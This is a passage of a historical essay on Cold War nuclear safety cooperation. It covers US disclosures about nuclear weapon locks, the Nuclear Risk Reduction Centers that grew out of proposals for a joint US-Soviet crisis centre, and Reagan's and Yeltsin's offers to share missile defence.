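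The objection was reasonable, since the American generals had accepted PALs for a very similar reason. But it assumed that without locks the Soviet leaders would keep their warheads in storage when they thought war was close. They might well have brought them out anyway, and an alert force without locks would have been worse for everyone. The objection also weakened during the 1960s as the Soviet Union built missiles that could be kept ready with their warheads attached. By then Moscow had its own reasons to keep its forces highly ready, and the remaining question was how well it controlled the weapons.

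Officials also feared a backlash at home. Just after the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration would not have wanted to explain to Congress why it was helping Moscow improve its nuclear forces, even if only by making them safer. Sharing the information through a speech in Michigan and an article helped, because officials could truthfully have answered that they had told the Soviets nothing they had not also told an American audience.

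### Soviet locks

In October 1962 the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba had no coded locks, and orders from Moscow were the main restraint on the officers who held them. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that crews of later Soviet missiles needed codes from the General Staff in Moscow to launch them. The Soviets added these controls after the American disclosures, which fits the claim that the disclosures helped, but the timing alone does not prove it.

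The other evidence is mostly indirect. Historians point to an article by Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet missile forces from 1972 to 1985. A commander's public writing can show that the Soviet military took safeguards seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of where the safeguards came from. A Soviet marshal had little reason to credit the Pentagon. Western studies of the 1980s, including Stephen Meyer's work on Soviet nuclear operations and Stein and Feaver's history, had to judge Soviet practice without access to the decisions behind it.

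Soviet leaders also had their own strong motive for locking their weapons. The Communist Party had always watched its officers closely, and Bellovin describes a system in which the military, the KGB and a political officer shared control. A government that already divided control among rival organisations could easily have thought of dividing it with a code. The appeal must have been obvious during the Cuban crisis, when Nikita Khrushchev had nuclear weapons on an island thousands of miles from Moscow.

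Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, denied in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Soviets had PALs. He wrote that the United States offered them the technology in 1971 and that they declined, preferring to rely on "people watching people who watched still other people". Anatoli Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped to plan the deployment in Cuba, implied in *Operation ANADYR* (1994) that there were technical controls at some point. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Reed meant American-type locks, inside the warhead. A Soviet system could have blocked the launch of a missile without a lock in the warhead, and the Soviets may also have treated their missiles differently from their bombs and shells.

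The Soviets' rejection of the 1971 offer is also unsurprising, whatever they thought of the idea. Any officer who suspected a trap could have argued that the makers of an American-designed lock might know how to use it to disable a Soviet warhead. Soviet engineers could avoid this risk by building their own lock from a general description.

The American disclosures most likely encouraged a development that Soviet leaders had their own reasons to pursue, and perhaps brought it forward. That effect is modest, but the disclosures required no treaty, joint institution or Soviet promise, and there is no sign that they helped Moscow overcome an American lock. The United States would have been no worse off if the Soviets had ignored them.

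In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary". Each government could therefore choose its own safeguards, and neither had to install locks, describe them or let the other inspect them.

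### Sharing the designs

In 1987 the political scientist Dan Caldwell reopened the question in an article in *Survival* that described PALs and proposed sharing them. By then the American locks were much harder to defeat than those of 1962, and their designs contained much more worth hiding. The obvious worry was that an enemy who understood a PAL could learn to defeat it.

The danger of disclosing a lock's design depends on what the design reveals. In a good lock, the secret is the code, and taking the mechanism apart should not reveal it. Bellovin inferred from the safety literature that weapon designers followed this principle. The earliest PALs did not fully meet it, because they relied on a thief not knowing which wires to join. Later weapons relied less on such ignorance, but their protective skins may still have been vulnerable to someone who knew exactly where the sensors were and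 what they detected.

A state or group with no nuclear weapons would gain far more from learning how to unlock a stolen American bomb than the Soviet Union would, since the Soviets had thousands of their own weapons and little need to steal one. The danger was therefore partly that the designs might pass from Moscow to others.

A second danger did concern Moscow directly. If a weapon disables itself when it detects an attack on its lock, an enemy can stop it from working by triggering that protection. A saboteur could enter wrong codes until the weapon shut down, and in wartime a defender might try to produce the signals that trigger the protection. American designers knew that the weapon's protective skin had to resist attempts to cause failures. The skin could detect X-rays, which were also a possible means of defence against incoming warheads. Detailed drawings would have helped a Soviet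 engineer look for such a weakness, but McNaughton's speech could not.

Designs might also have revealed something about the warhead, since the lock has to fit around its arming and firing system. This is only a possibility, because the full designs remain secret, but it would help explain why officials were willing to discuss the purpose of PALs without publishing how they worked. China and Pakistan later asked for the technology itself, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a wider theory of technology transfer on such cases. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI, suggesting that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation.

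## Plans for a jointly staffed crisis centre, 1982 to 1988

A leader who misreads an explosion, an exercise or a radar screen might order a nuclear launch, and locks that prevent firing without orders would not stop it. In the early 1980s several American senators and scholars proposed reducing this danger with a crisis centre where American and Soviet officers would work side by side. In 1987 the two governments settled for the much smaller Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have no shared staff.

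### Officers in one room

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson introduced an amendment to the annual defence bill that required the Pentagon to study a military crisis control centre. In the debate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83*, Nunn argued that none of the proposals for a nuclear freeze would make an accidental war less likely.

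William Perry, a former Pentagon official who later became Secretary of Defense, described a crisis centre with two jointly staffed stations, one in Washington and one in Moscow. His design appears in a 1983 Stanford study, *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*. In 1984 William Ury, who directed a project on nuclear negotiation at Harvard, and Richard Smoke, a political scientist who studied escalation, wrote a report on crisis control for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They thought crises were dangerous because the stakes were high, time was short, and leaders were uncertain about what was happening and had few usable options. A centre could not lower the stakes, but it might help with the other problems. Ury's 1985 book, *Beyond the Hotline*, also put Soviets beside Americans in both capitals, according to a review in the Los Angeles Times.

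These planners mainly had in mind a nuclear explosion that neither superpower had caused, such as the bombing of a port during a tense week for which nobody claimed responsibility. The functions they proposed suggest roughly what a shift of American and Soviet staff would have done in that case.

In the first minutes, the American and Soviet duty officers would each ask their own command whether it had fired or lost a weapon, and whether its satellites and radars had detected a missile. They would tell each other the answers and report to their own leaders. If neither side had detected a launch, a smuggled bomb or an accident would look more likely than a missile attack.

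Within the hour, both militaries would probably raise their alert levels. The officers would explain these moves as they happened, for instance that bombers were taking off to avoid being caught on the ground. Over the following hours, specialists would compare what they knew about stolen material and terrorist groups, and follow procedures the two governments had agreed on beforehand. Analysis of the debris might eventually give clues to where the bomb came from. The two leaders would still decide for themselves whether to retaliate, and against whom.

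Officers sitting in one room could have asked each other follow-up questions and got answers in seconds. But each officer could only have passed on what his own capital told him, and the other side would have had to decide whether to believe it.

Trusting the other side's officers would have been a much bigger problem in a false alarm. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false. An American colleague beside him would have said that the United States had launched nothing, but he would have said the same during a real attack, either because he had orders to lie or because nobody had told him about it.

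### The Pentagon's objections

Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, sent Congress his report, *Direct Communications Links and Other Measures to Enhance Stability*, on 11 April 1983. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) summarises it. Weinberger thought an international centre in a neutral country infeasible and a US-Soviet centre premature. He recommended four other measures:

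1. adding a facsimile machine to the hotline between the two leaders
2. opening a direct link between the two militaries
3. giving each government a faster data link to its embassy in the other's capital
4. agreeing with other states to consult if terrorists were involved in a nuclear incident

President Reagan accepted all four in May. The Soviet Union agreed to improve the hotline in 1984 but showed little interest in the military and embassy links. The Pentagon had not permanently ruled out a crisis centre. It suggested that experience with the military link might show how to make one safe enough.

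One worry about a jointly staffed centre was espionage. Soviet officers in Washington would have worked every day in a building connected to the American command system, and even a truthful answer could have revealed something secret. An American who said within two minutes that no missile had been launched would have shown how fast his country's satellites worked. If the Soviet officer doubted him, the American could have shown him the data, which would have revealed more about the satellites, or asked him to trust the answer, in which case a written message would have worked almost as well.

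The Pentagon also feared that Moscow would use the centre to plant false information. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a report for a Washington research institute, Blechman and Krepon (1986) conceded both risks but replied that any dealings with the Soviet Union carried them and that professional staff could manage them. Moscow could already lie through its embassy, but a lie told through an emergency channel would have reached officials who had only minutes to judge it and who might have been more willing to believe someone they had worked with for months. Being caught would have ruined the channel, so Moscow would have had a reason to be honest in minor incidents, but not necessarily when it was preparing for war.

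Weinberger also warned in his report that a centre would add a "cumbersome, extra layer" to decisions when speed mattered most. Blechman and Krepon replied that leaders would still use diplomats and the hotline, while the centres would pass technical information between experts. This would have avoided delay as long as leaders felt free to act without waiting for the centres.

A centre with wider powers could also have competed with the heads of government. If a Soviet officer at the centre said one thing and the Soviet leader another, Washington would have had to decide which to believe. Blechman and Krepon therefore thought it unwise to settle any substantive dispute through the centres. The Senate committee, by contrast, thought the centres might handle very sensitive discussions and even negotiations, so it wanted the Secretary of State to have authority over the American one. The Pentagon's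 worry was much more serious for the committee's version than for Blechman and Krepon's.

Some also objected on political grounds that a standing centre would give Moscow a legitimate way to bring any crisis up for discussion, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 was arguably such a crisis. Moscow proposed that the superpowers send troops to the region together and hinted that it might send its own if Washington declined, and Washington responded by putting its forces on alert.

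In November 1983 a working group that Nunn and Warner had set up published its reply. Its members included Perry, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger and the retired general Brent Scowcroft. The group welcomed Weinberger's four measures but said better equipment did not deal with the political side of a crisis. For that, each country needed particular people and offices responsible for preventing nuclear crises. Blechman and Krepon later added that without such an office, officials would keep putting more immediate business first. This was probably the best argument for a centre, but each country could have set up such an office without foreign staff.

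### Two offices and a data link

Supporters of a centre gradually gave up on mixed shifts. The working group proposed a national centre in each capital, with liaison officers from the other side as a first step towards joint staffing. Barry Blechman belonged to that group, but the report he wrote with Michael Krepon three years later recommended separate centres, each staffed by its own country. Liaison officers from the other power's embassy could visit under escort. Nunn and Warner supported this version.

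Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and formal negotiations began in January 1987. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official well known for his distrust of arms control, was one of the two heads of the American delegation in May (Reagan Library, 1987). The two foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September. That December the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the plan for mixed crews had been abandoned, though each side would still let designated liaison officers into its centre.

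Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut down the senators' plan to limit the influence of Congress. According to CIA reports cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), however, the American delegation suggested various roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, while the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. Moscow therefore helped to narrow what the centres would do, but the proposal for mixed shifts had lost its main American sponsors before the formal talks began.

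Under the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, as published by the State Department, each centre acts for its own government and under its control, and each government chooses its own staff. Representatives of the two centres meet at least once a year. According to the State Department's commentary, the centres do not replace the hotline or ordinary diplomacy and have no role in managing crises.

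A protocol specified two satellite circuits, one on the international Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Statsionar system, to carry faxes at 4,800 bits per second. Each centre would write in its own language, and the receiver would translate. Operators could also type to each other to coordinate transmissions. A microprocessor would encrypt each fax by combining it with random data from a floppy disk, and the embassies would deliver the keys. This method meant that neither government had to show the other a cipher it used elsewhere.

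At first the agreement required notice of only two kinds of ballistic missile launch: planned launches beyond a country's own territory toward the other country, and launches that might endanger ships or aircraft at sea. Either side could also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. The governments soon added notices under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed that December to eliminate a class of missiles. In May 1988 they signed another agreement, printed by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), to give notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch through the centres. Since 1990, NonPro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) has also required each country to announce one major heavy bomber exercise a year, at least 14 days ahead.

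This design avoided most of the Pentagon's objections. No Soviet officer sat in the American centre, and each government decided what to put in its messages. The treaties fixed most of the contents in advance, so the staff had little to negotiate and no leader had to wait for them. A false notice was still possible, but the other side could often check it, since its satellites would detect a missile launch and its inspectors would visit a base. Unlike the mixed staff at the Berlin Air Safety Center, a mixed crisis staff would have needed each side's most secret information during a crisis, when sharing it was riskiest.

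The centres were also useful immediately, because the two governments needed a fast and reliable way to announce inspections and missile movements under the INF Treaty. A Soviet general told Warner that the centres would be "monitoring the heartbeat of this treaty". Although the idea came from the fear of accidental war, most of the centres' work was for arms control. American and Russian officers did not work together on missile warning until the temporary Year 2000 centre, which was also a trial for the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC).

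### The centres since 1988

The American centre opened in the State Department on 22 March 1988 and began formal operations on 1 April. Its Soviet counterpart was in the Ministry of Defence. By the end of the year the two had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, almost all about the INF Treaty, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The American centre later took on agreements about conventional and chemical weapons, and by 2012 it was exchanging messages with more than 55 governments.

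No treaty required the centre's best-known message. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels, while the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was due to the emergency and not directed at Russia. Nunn and Warner had wanted a centre for situations much like this, and sending the message required no Russian officer in Washington. It is hard to tell how much the message mattered, since Vladimir Putin was also the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush.

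Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry that it would launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the officers watching for missiles, and Russia put its strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached those officers. That is plausible because the centre belonged to the Ministry of Defence, but someone there would still have had to pass the notice on.

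From 2011 the centres dealt with each other mainly over New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices under it, on matters such as missile movements, bomber flights and inspections. The notices continued without interruption after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the American centre sent 1,182 and received 891, both more than in 2021.

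In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine's defence. The United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, hoping Russia would resume its own. Both governments said they would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement, and operators kept testing the line several times a day. In November 2024 a Pentagon spokeswoman said Russia had used the line to give brief warning before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

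New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined Putin's offer to keep to its main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The centres stayed open because the 1987 agreement has no end date and either government must give twelve months' written notice to leave it. Neither appears to have given notice, or to have published figures for traffic since February. Both must still announce missile launches and the yearly bomber exercise, so the line probably still carries those notices along with test messages. But neither government has to report the movements of individual missiles and bombers any more, and those reports had made up most of the traffic.

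## Reagan's offer to share missile defence, 1983 to 1993

The Reagan administration would not let Soviet officers work in an American crisis centre, but in the same years the president repeatedly offered Moscow a share in SDI, his research programme on missile defence. He offered to transfer the technology, but Mikhail Gorbachev never believed the offer. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the deal failed because they could not settle where the United States might test SDI. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, proposed a defence that the two countries would build and run together, but the talks that followed lapsed within about a year.

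### Changing terms

Reagan announced research into missile defence in a television address on 23 March 1983. He admitted that a defence combined with offensive weapons could look like preparation for an attack, but he did not offer to share the technology. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said the Americans wanted to leave his country unable to strike back. On 29 March Reagan told reporters that a future president with a working defence could, among other options, give it to the Soviets to prove that neither side needed its missiles any longer. By the election debate of October 1984 he was describing this as his own plan, and his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to giving Moscow America's most advanced technology.

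The terms kept changing after that:

| Date | What Moscow would receive | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | The same defence as the Americans | Once a future president had one | None stated |
| November 1985 | Visits to laboratories, research findings and any defence that worked | Visits during the research, the rest after it succeeded | No firm condition, though Reagan wanted both sides to halve their offensive weapons meanwhile |
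| July 1986 | The "benefits" of a defence | After 1991, when either side wanted to deploy one | Agreement to eliminate both sides' ballistic missiles |
| 11 October 1986 | The benefits of a defence, under a treaty signed at once | As the ballistic missiles disappeared | Elimination of the missiles, and a defence that proved feasible |
| 12 October 1986, morning | Research with defensive uses, under a binding treaty | Not stated | Not stated |
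| 12 October 1986, last American text | Only the right to deploy a defence of its own | After 1996 | Elimination of both sides' ballistic missiles |

Reagan first put the idea to Gorbachev at their Geneva summit in November 1985. According to the American minutes, published as *Cold War* (1985), he proposed "open laboratories", where Soviet scientists could see that SDI was not producing offensive weapons. In that one session he used "share" for very different commitments, promising to share research, findings, and any defence that worked. At one point he said that whichever country built a defence first would share it with the other.

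Gorbachev agreed that laboratories should open, but only after the two countries had banned space weapons. In 1946 Andrei Gromyko had also wanted a ban to come before inspection. Here there was a good reason for that order, because without a ban, Soviet visitors could have watched lawful research but would have had no grounds to object to it. Gorbachev also questioned Reagan's sincerity, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. When Reagan asked whether his offer didn't answer Soviet suspicions, Gorbachev replied that he had already given the Soviet view.

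In a letter of 25 July 1986, Reagan proposed a procedure for carrying out his promise, tied to the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Until the end of 1991, both countries would do only the research, development and testing that the treaty allowed. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating both sides' ballistic missiles. The two governments would then have two years to negotiate. If they failed to agree, either could deploy its defence alone after giving six months' notice.

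The last step undid much of the promise, because a government that preferred to keep its defence to itself could have offered a plan it knew the other would refuse, waited two years and deployed. Sharing also depended on abolishing ballistic missiles, which Reagan wanted but his military did not. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned after Reykjavik that giving up the missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. This condition might therefore never have been met, even if Moscow had accepted it.

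### Oil drills and milk factories

Gorbachev opened the Reykjavik summit on the morning of 11 October by proposing deep cuts. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, his package included halving strategic weapons and having both countries promise to observe the ABM Treaty for ten years. During that time, they would confine any space-based parts of a missile defence to laboratories.

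Reagan answered that afternoon from a prepared paper. In the American record, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said he understood the Soviet fear that the United States might strike first and use its defence to stop Soviet retaliation. He offered to sign a treaty immediately that would commit the United States to share the benefits of a defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. Without ballistic missiles, he argued, neither side could combine a defence with a disarming first strike, and bombers and cruise missiles were too slow for a surprise attack. The defence would then protect both countries against cheating and against missiles from elsewhere. He also reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to put nuclear weapons under international control when no other country had them.

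Gorbachev did not address the offer until the end of the session. He said that SDI did not worry him militarily, because the Soviet Union would answer it in some other way than by copying it. But he said he could not convince his people and allies to start disarming while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed. Reagan then suggested that both sides go ahead, and that if the Soviets found something better they could give it to the Americans. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

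Other versions of the reply differ in detail, but there is little doubt about what Gorbachev meant. In the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot*, which repeats a New York Times report, he complains that the Americans did not even share oil and gas technology. The National Security Archive, which has compared the full American and Soviet transcripts of the summit, describes them as remarkably congruent, though its own summary mentions milking machines where the American note-taker wrote "milk factories". Oil equipment was an apt example, because Washington had tightened controls on such exports in December 1981 to punish Moscow over martial law in Poland.

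This was a strong argument from past conduct, but it overlooked that sharing a missile defence could make the United States safer, whereas selling the Soviets a milk factory did not. A Soviet leader with a defence would have had less reason to fear an American attack and so less reason to fire early. Reagan made much the same point the next morning. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records him saying that the United States would share the fruits of its research out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. This was the best reason he gave for believing him, but a later president might see more advantage in being the only one with a defence.

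That morning George Shultz, the Secretary of State, also suggested that negotiators work on a cooperative transition to missile defence. Gorbachev interrupted him to say that the Soviets did not recognise the concept. The United States intended to deploy SDI, and the Soviet Union would not help arrange it. Accepting a share would have meant agreeing that both countries should have such defences, and Gorbachev wanted to keep them out of space altogether.

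The last American proposal that afternoon no longer included the offer to share. The Soviet record, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, shows Reagan reading out a text under which both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, halve their strategic weapons in the first five, and eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. Each could then deploy a defence unless they agreed otherwise. Neither leader mentioned sharing in the rest of the conversation. A right to build a defence was much less useful to Moscow than a promise of help, since the Americans had more money and expected to be ahead.

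Reagan restored the offer when he described the summit on television the next day. In his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), he said he had proposed a treaty that would let Soviet observers watch SDI tests. If the defence proved practical, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles and then share its benefits. This was the clearest order of steps he ever gave in public. It combined the open laboratories of 1985 with the conditions of 1986, and it left the most important transfer until after the Soviets had given up their missiles.

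### One word in the ABM Treaty

The summit broke down over the word "laboratory". The ABM Treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences but did not mention research. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development applied once work moved from the laboratory to field tests. In October 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that a broader reading was justified, which would allow field tests of new kinds of defence, such as lasers in space, but said it would keep SDI within the older reading for the time being.

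Gorbachev's limit was close to what Smith had told the Senate, at least for space weapons. It may have been stricter for ground-based defences, which the treaty allowed both countries to test at agreed ranges. Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers at Reykjavik, recalled that the demand confirmed his belief that Gorbachev wanted a stricter treaty than the one the two countries had signed. During a break the advisers convinced Reagan that Gorbachev was simply trying to kill SDI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the American position was that the treaty would stay in force for ten years but would allow space-based defences to be developed and tested, though not deployed.

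The two leaders spent their last session on this difference. Gorbachev said ten years of laboratory work would keep SDI alive, and that he would sign within two minutes if Reagan accepted the limit. Reagan said research sometimes had to leave the laboratory, and that his critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people. Gorbachev feared that his colleagues would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space and get ready to deploy at the end of the ten years while the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles. When Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, Gorbachev replied that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but not this one.

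The offer to share was Reagan's main answer to the fear behind the laboratory limit. If Gorbachev had believed the Soviet Union would get the same defence at the same time, tests in space would have mattered less to him. Since he did not, he wanted a restriction that took effect at once and that he could check. The two sides never negotiated over what the Americans would hand over, and Gorbachev did not offer to drop the limit in return for better sharing terms, so the offer did not cause the breakdown. But it may have made Reagan less willing to compromise. He thought of SDI as a gift to both countries and had trouble seeing why anyone should want to restrict it.

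On 30 October the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. The change suggests that a compromise on the meaning of "laboratory" was possible. The National Security Archive goes further and concludes that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula, which seems too strong because the two men had argued most about tests in space. By the time Moscow was ready to propose a compromise, the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan at home.

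### Why the order mattered

A simple calculation, using hypothetical numbers rather than the real forces of the 1980s, shows why it was not enough for Moscow to receive a defence eventually. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and the attacker fires all of them at the other side's missiles. Each warhead that arrives destroys 0.7 of a missile on average, and a defence stops 80 per cent of incoming warheads.

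If only the attacker has a defence, all 1,000 of its warheads arrive and destroy 700 missiles. The victim fires the remaining 300 in reply, and the defence stops 240 of them, so 60 warheads get through. If both sides have a defence, only 200 of the attacker's warheads arrive, and they destroy 140 missiles. The victim fires the remaining 860 in reply, and 172 get through. The last column of the table gives the result if the victim fires everything as soon as its early warning system reports an attack.

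| Who has a defence | Missiles that survive the attack | Warheads that get through if the victim waits | Warheads that get through if it fires on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Attacker only | 300 | 60 | 200 |
| Both sides | 860 | 172 | 200 |

The row in which only the attacker has a defence describes the years between the first American deployment and the first Soviet one. In those years an American president could expect a much weaker reply to a first strike, and the Soviet leaders would know it. If they waited to find out whether a warning was real, they would also lose most of their power to retaliate. Once both sides had a defence, waiting would reduce the number of warheads that got through only from 200 to 172. A shared defence could therefore have made a false alarm less dangerous, but if the United States had shared it late, the danger would have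 risen in the meantime.

Cutting the number of missiles makes a gap in defences more dangerous. If each side has only 500 missiles and only the attacker has a defence, 150 of the other side's missiles survive the attack and 30 warheads get through in reply. Gorbachev's complaint at Reykjavik was close to this. Reagan's last text forbade deploying defences until all ballistic missiles were gone, which would have removed the problem. But a country that had tested in space for ten years could have left the treaty halfway through the cuts and deployed quickly, when the other side had already destroyed many of its missiles.

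The model leaves out most of what would have decided a real war. Both countries also had bombers and submarines, many of which would have survived a first strike. Many missiles carried several warheads, so an attacker could have destroyed more missiles than it fired. The share of missiles a real defence stopped would have varied with the attack, and would probably have been higher against a few surviving missiles than against a thousand fired together. That would make the one-sided case even worse than the table shows, although the victim could have used decoys or attacked the defence itself. The model also can't show how many warheads are enough to deter. Sixty would have devastated either country, and no sane leader would have counted on the defence to work as designed the first time it was used.

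Reagan tended to treat equal defences and a stable path to them as the same thing. He told Gorbachev that any transition should be fair and stable at every stage. To achieve this by sharing, the two countries would have had to deploy at the same pace, so the Americans would have had to give the Soviets designs, parts and factory methods years before finishing their own system. Reagan never offered that. In every version of his offer, the Soviets would receive the defence only after it worked, and usually only after the missiles had been eliminated.

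### Whether Reagan meant it

The National Security Archive calls the offer "apparently sincere", and the evidence supports this. Reagan repeated the idea for years, in private as well as in public, although it embarrassed his own officials. Jack Matlock, his adviser on Soviet affairs, recalled that officials tried to leave it out of the president's letters and that Reagan insisted on putting it back. If Reagan had wanted only a debating point, he would have had little reason to argue for the idea privately with people who already supported SDI.

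Reagan raised the idea again on 8 September 1987, at a meeting with his senior national security officials. He asked why the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to give each other all the information about their defences when either was ready to deploy. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, did not believe the United States could ever do that. General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that the Soviets could use much of the technology for other purposes, including offensive ones. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called it the largest transfer of technology the West had ever known and said the Soviets could then easily find countermeasures.

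Officials had already tried to narrow the promise in public. Soon after Reykjavik, according to the Soviet press, the national security adviser John Poindexter told foreign journalists that the president was not offering Moscow the technical documents for SDI. This was consistent with the July letter and the paper Reagan had read out at Reykjavik, which promised "benefits" and not technology. Talking points that the National Security Council staff wrote on 14 October, quoted in the State Department's note, describe SDI as a defence for the United States and its allies and as a lever to make the Soviets negotiate. The quoted lines do not mention sharing it. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, wrote in her memoirs that the thought of giving away such a lead in technology horrified her.

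Gorbachev was probably wrong to doubt Reagan's sincerity but right to doubt that the United States would keep the promise. Reagan would have left office long before there was anything to share, and the decision would have fallen to people like those who were already resisting it. A treaty would have bound them more firmly than Reagan's word, but two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it. The Archive suggests that Gorbachev might have done better to accept on the spot and leave Washington to deliver, which it expects the military and the foreign policy establishment would have fiercely opposed. Accepting would have embarrassed the administration, but Gorbachev would also have had to allow tests in space in return for a promise that Reagan's successors could break.

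### Sharing a defence without showing how to beat it

Adelman's objection would have applied even if the two governments had trusted each other's promises. Unlike a well-designed nuclear weapon lock, a missile defence has no secret code to protect it once an opponent knows how it works. It has to find a warhead among decoys and debris, track it and hit it within minutes. An opponent who knows what its sensors look for can build decoys that imitate a warhead or disguise the warhead as a decoy. Gorbachev's scientists had already told him that more warheads and decoys could defeat SDI cheaply. With the designs, they could have built a copy of the American system and tested those decoys against it.

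Washington could have tried to share less than the designs, and it is possible to see roughly what each choice would have meant:

- **Finished equipment in sealed units.** This would have protected the manufacturing methods for a time, but Soviet engineers could have opened the units or simply tested missiles against them. As with American-made locks, the Soviet military might also have suspected a hidden way to disable them.
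- **Protection as a service.** The United States could have run the whole system and promised to shoot down missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. It would have kept its secrets, but Moscow would have depended on an adversary to defend it, and the service would have been worthless against American missiles.
- **Tracking data.** Passing on what the sensors detected would have revealed less than the designs, though the data would still have given clues to how well the sensors worked. The Soviets would also have needed interceptors of their own to make use of it.

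None of these would have given the Soviet Union a defence it could rely on against the United States, and only such a defence would have changed the results in the table. The more fully the Americans shared the system, the better each side would have known how to defeat the other's. A shared defence might still have stopped a single missile fired by accident, or an attack by a third country that did not know its weaknesses. Sharing made sense against those threats. Reagan's favourite example was a madman who acquired a nuclear missile, but Gorbachev thought it absurd to build weapons in space because of one madman.

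Sharing the technology would also not have prevented its other uses. Gorbachev told Reagan at Geneva that weapons built to hit missiles from space might also be able to hit targets on the ground. Soviet commentators added that nearly all of them could destroy satellites, including those that warn of a missile attack. If both countries had owned such weapons, each could have blinded the other's early warning system, and a satellite that failed during a crisis would have looked like the start of an attack. Open laboratories might have shown what a device was for, but many devices could have been used for both defence and attack.

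### Yeltsin's joint defence

By 1991 the American government wanted a much smaller defence. In January President Bush redirected SDI towards stopping limited attacks of up to about 200 warheads. Such an attack might be an accidental or unauthorised launch, or come from a country with few missiles. In September he asked Moscow to permit limited non-nuclear defences. In October, in one of his last initiatives as Soviet leader, Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss the proposal and consider joint early warning systems.

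Yeltsin went further at the end of January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union broke up. He proposed that the two countries design, build and jointly operate a global defence in place of SDI. Two days later he told the United Nations Security Council that the system could combine a redirected SDI with technology from Russia's defence industry. Reagan had offered missile defence to the Soviet Union as a gift, which would have left each country with its own system. Yeltsin's plan made Russia a partner and supplier in a single system that both countries would run.

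The proposal had practical benefits for Russia. Its weapons designers had lost most of their orders, and American money could keep them at work. A joint system would also have given Moscow some influence over a defence that Washington might otherwise build alone. The Americans did want some Russian technology, and in 1992 the SDI office took delivery of two unfuelled Russian nuclear reactors designed to power satellites.

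The new purpose removed much of the difficulty about countermeasures. Neither country had to rely on the system against the other, so there was less risk in showing each other how it worked. Both still had to worry that the knowledge would reach a third country. Russian officers could also reasonably fear that a small defence would grow, because its radars, satellites and factories would take the longest to build, and once they existed the United States could have added interceptors fairly quickly.

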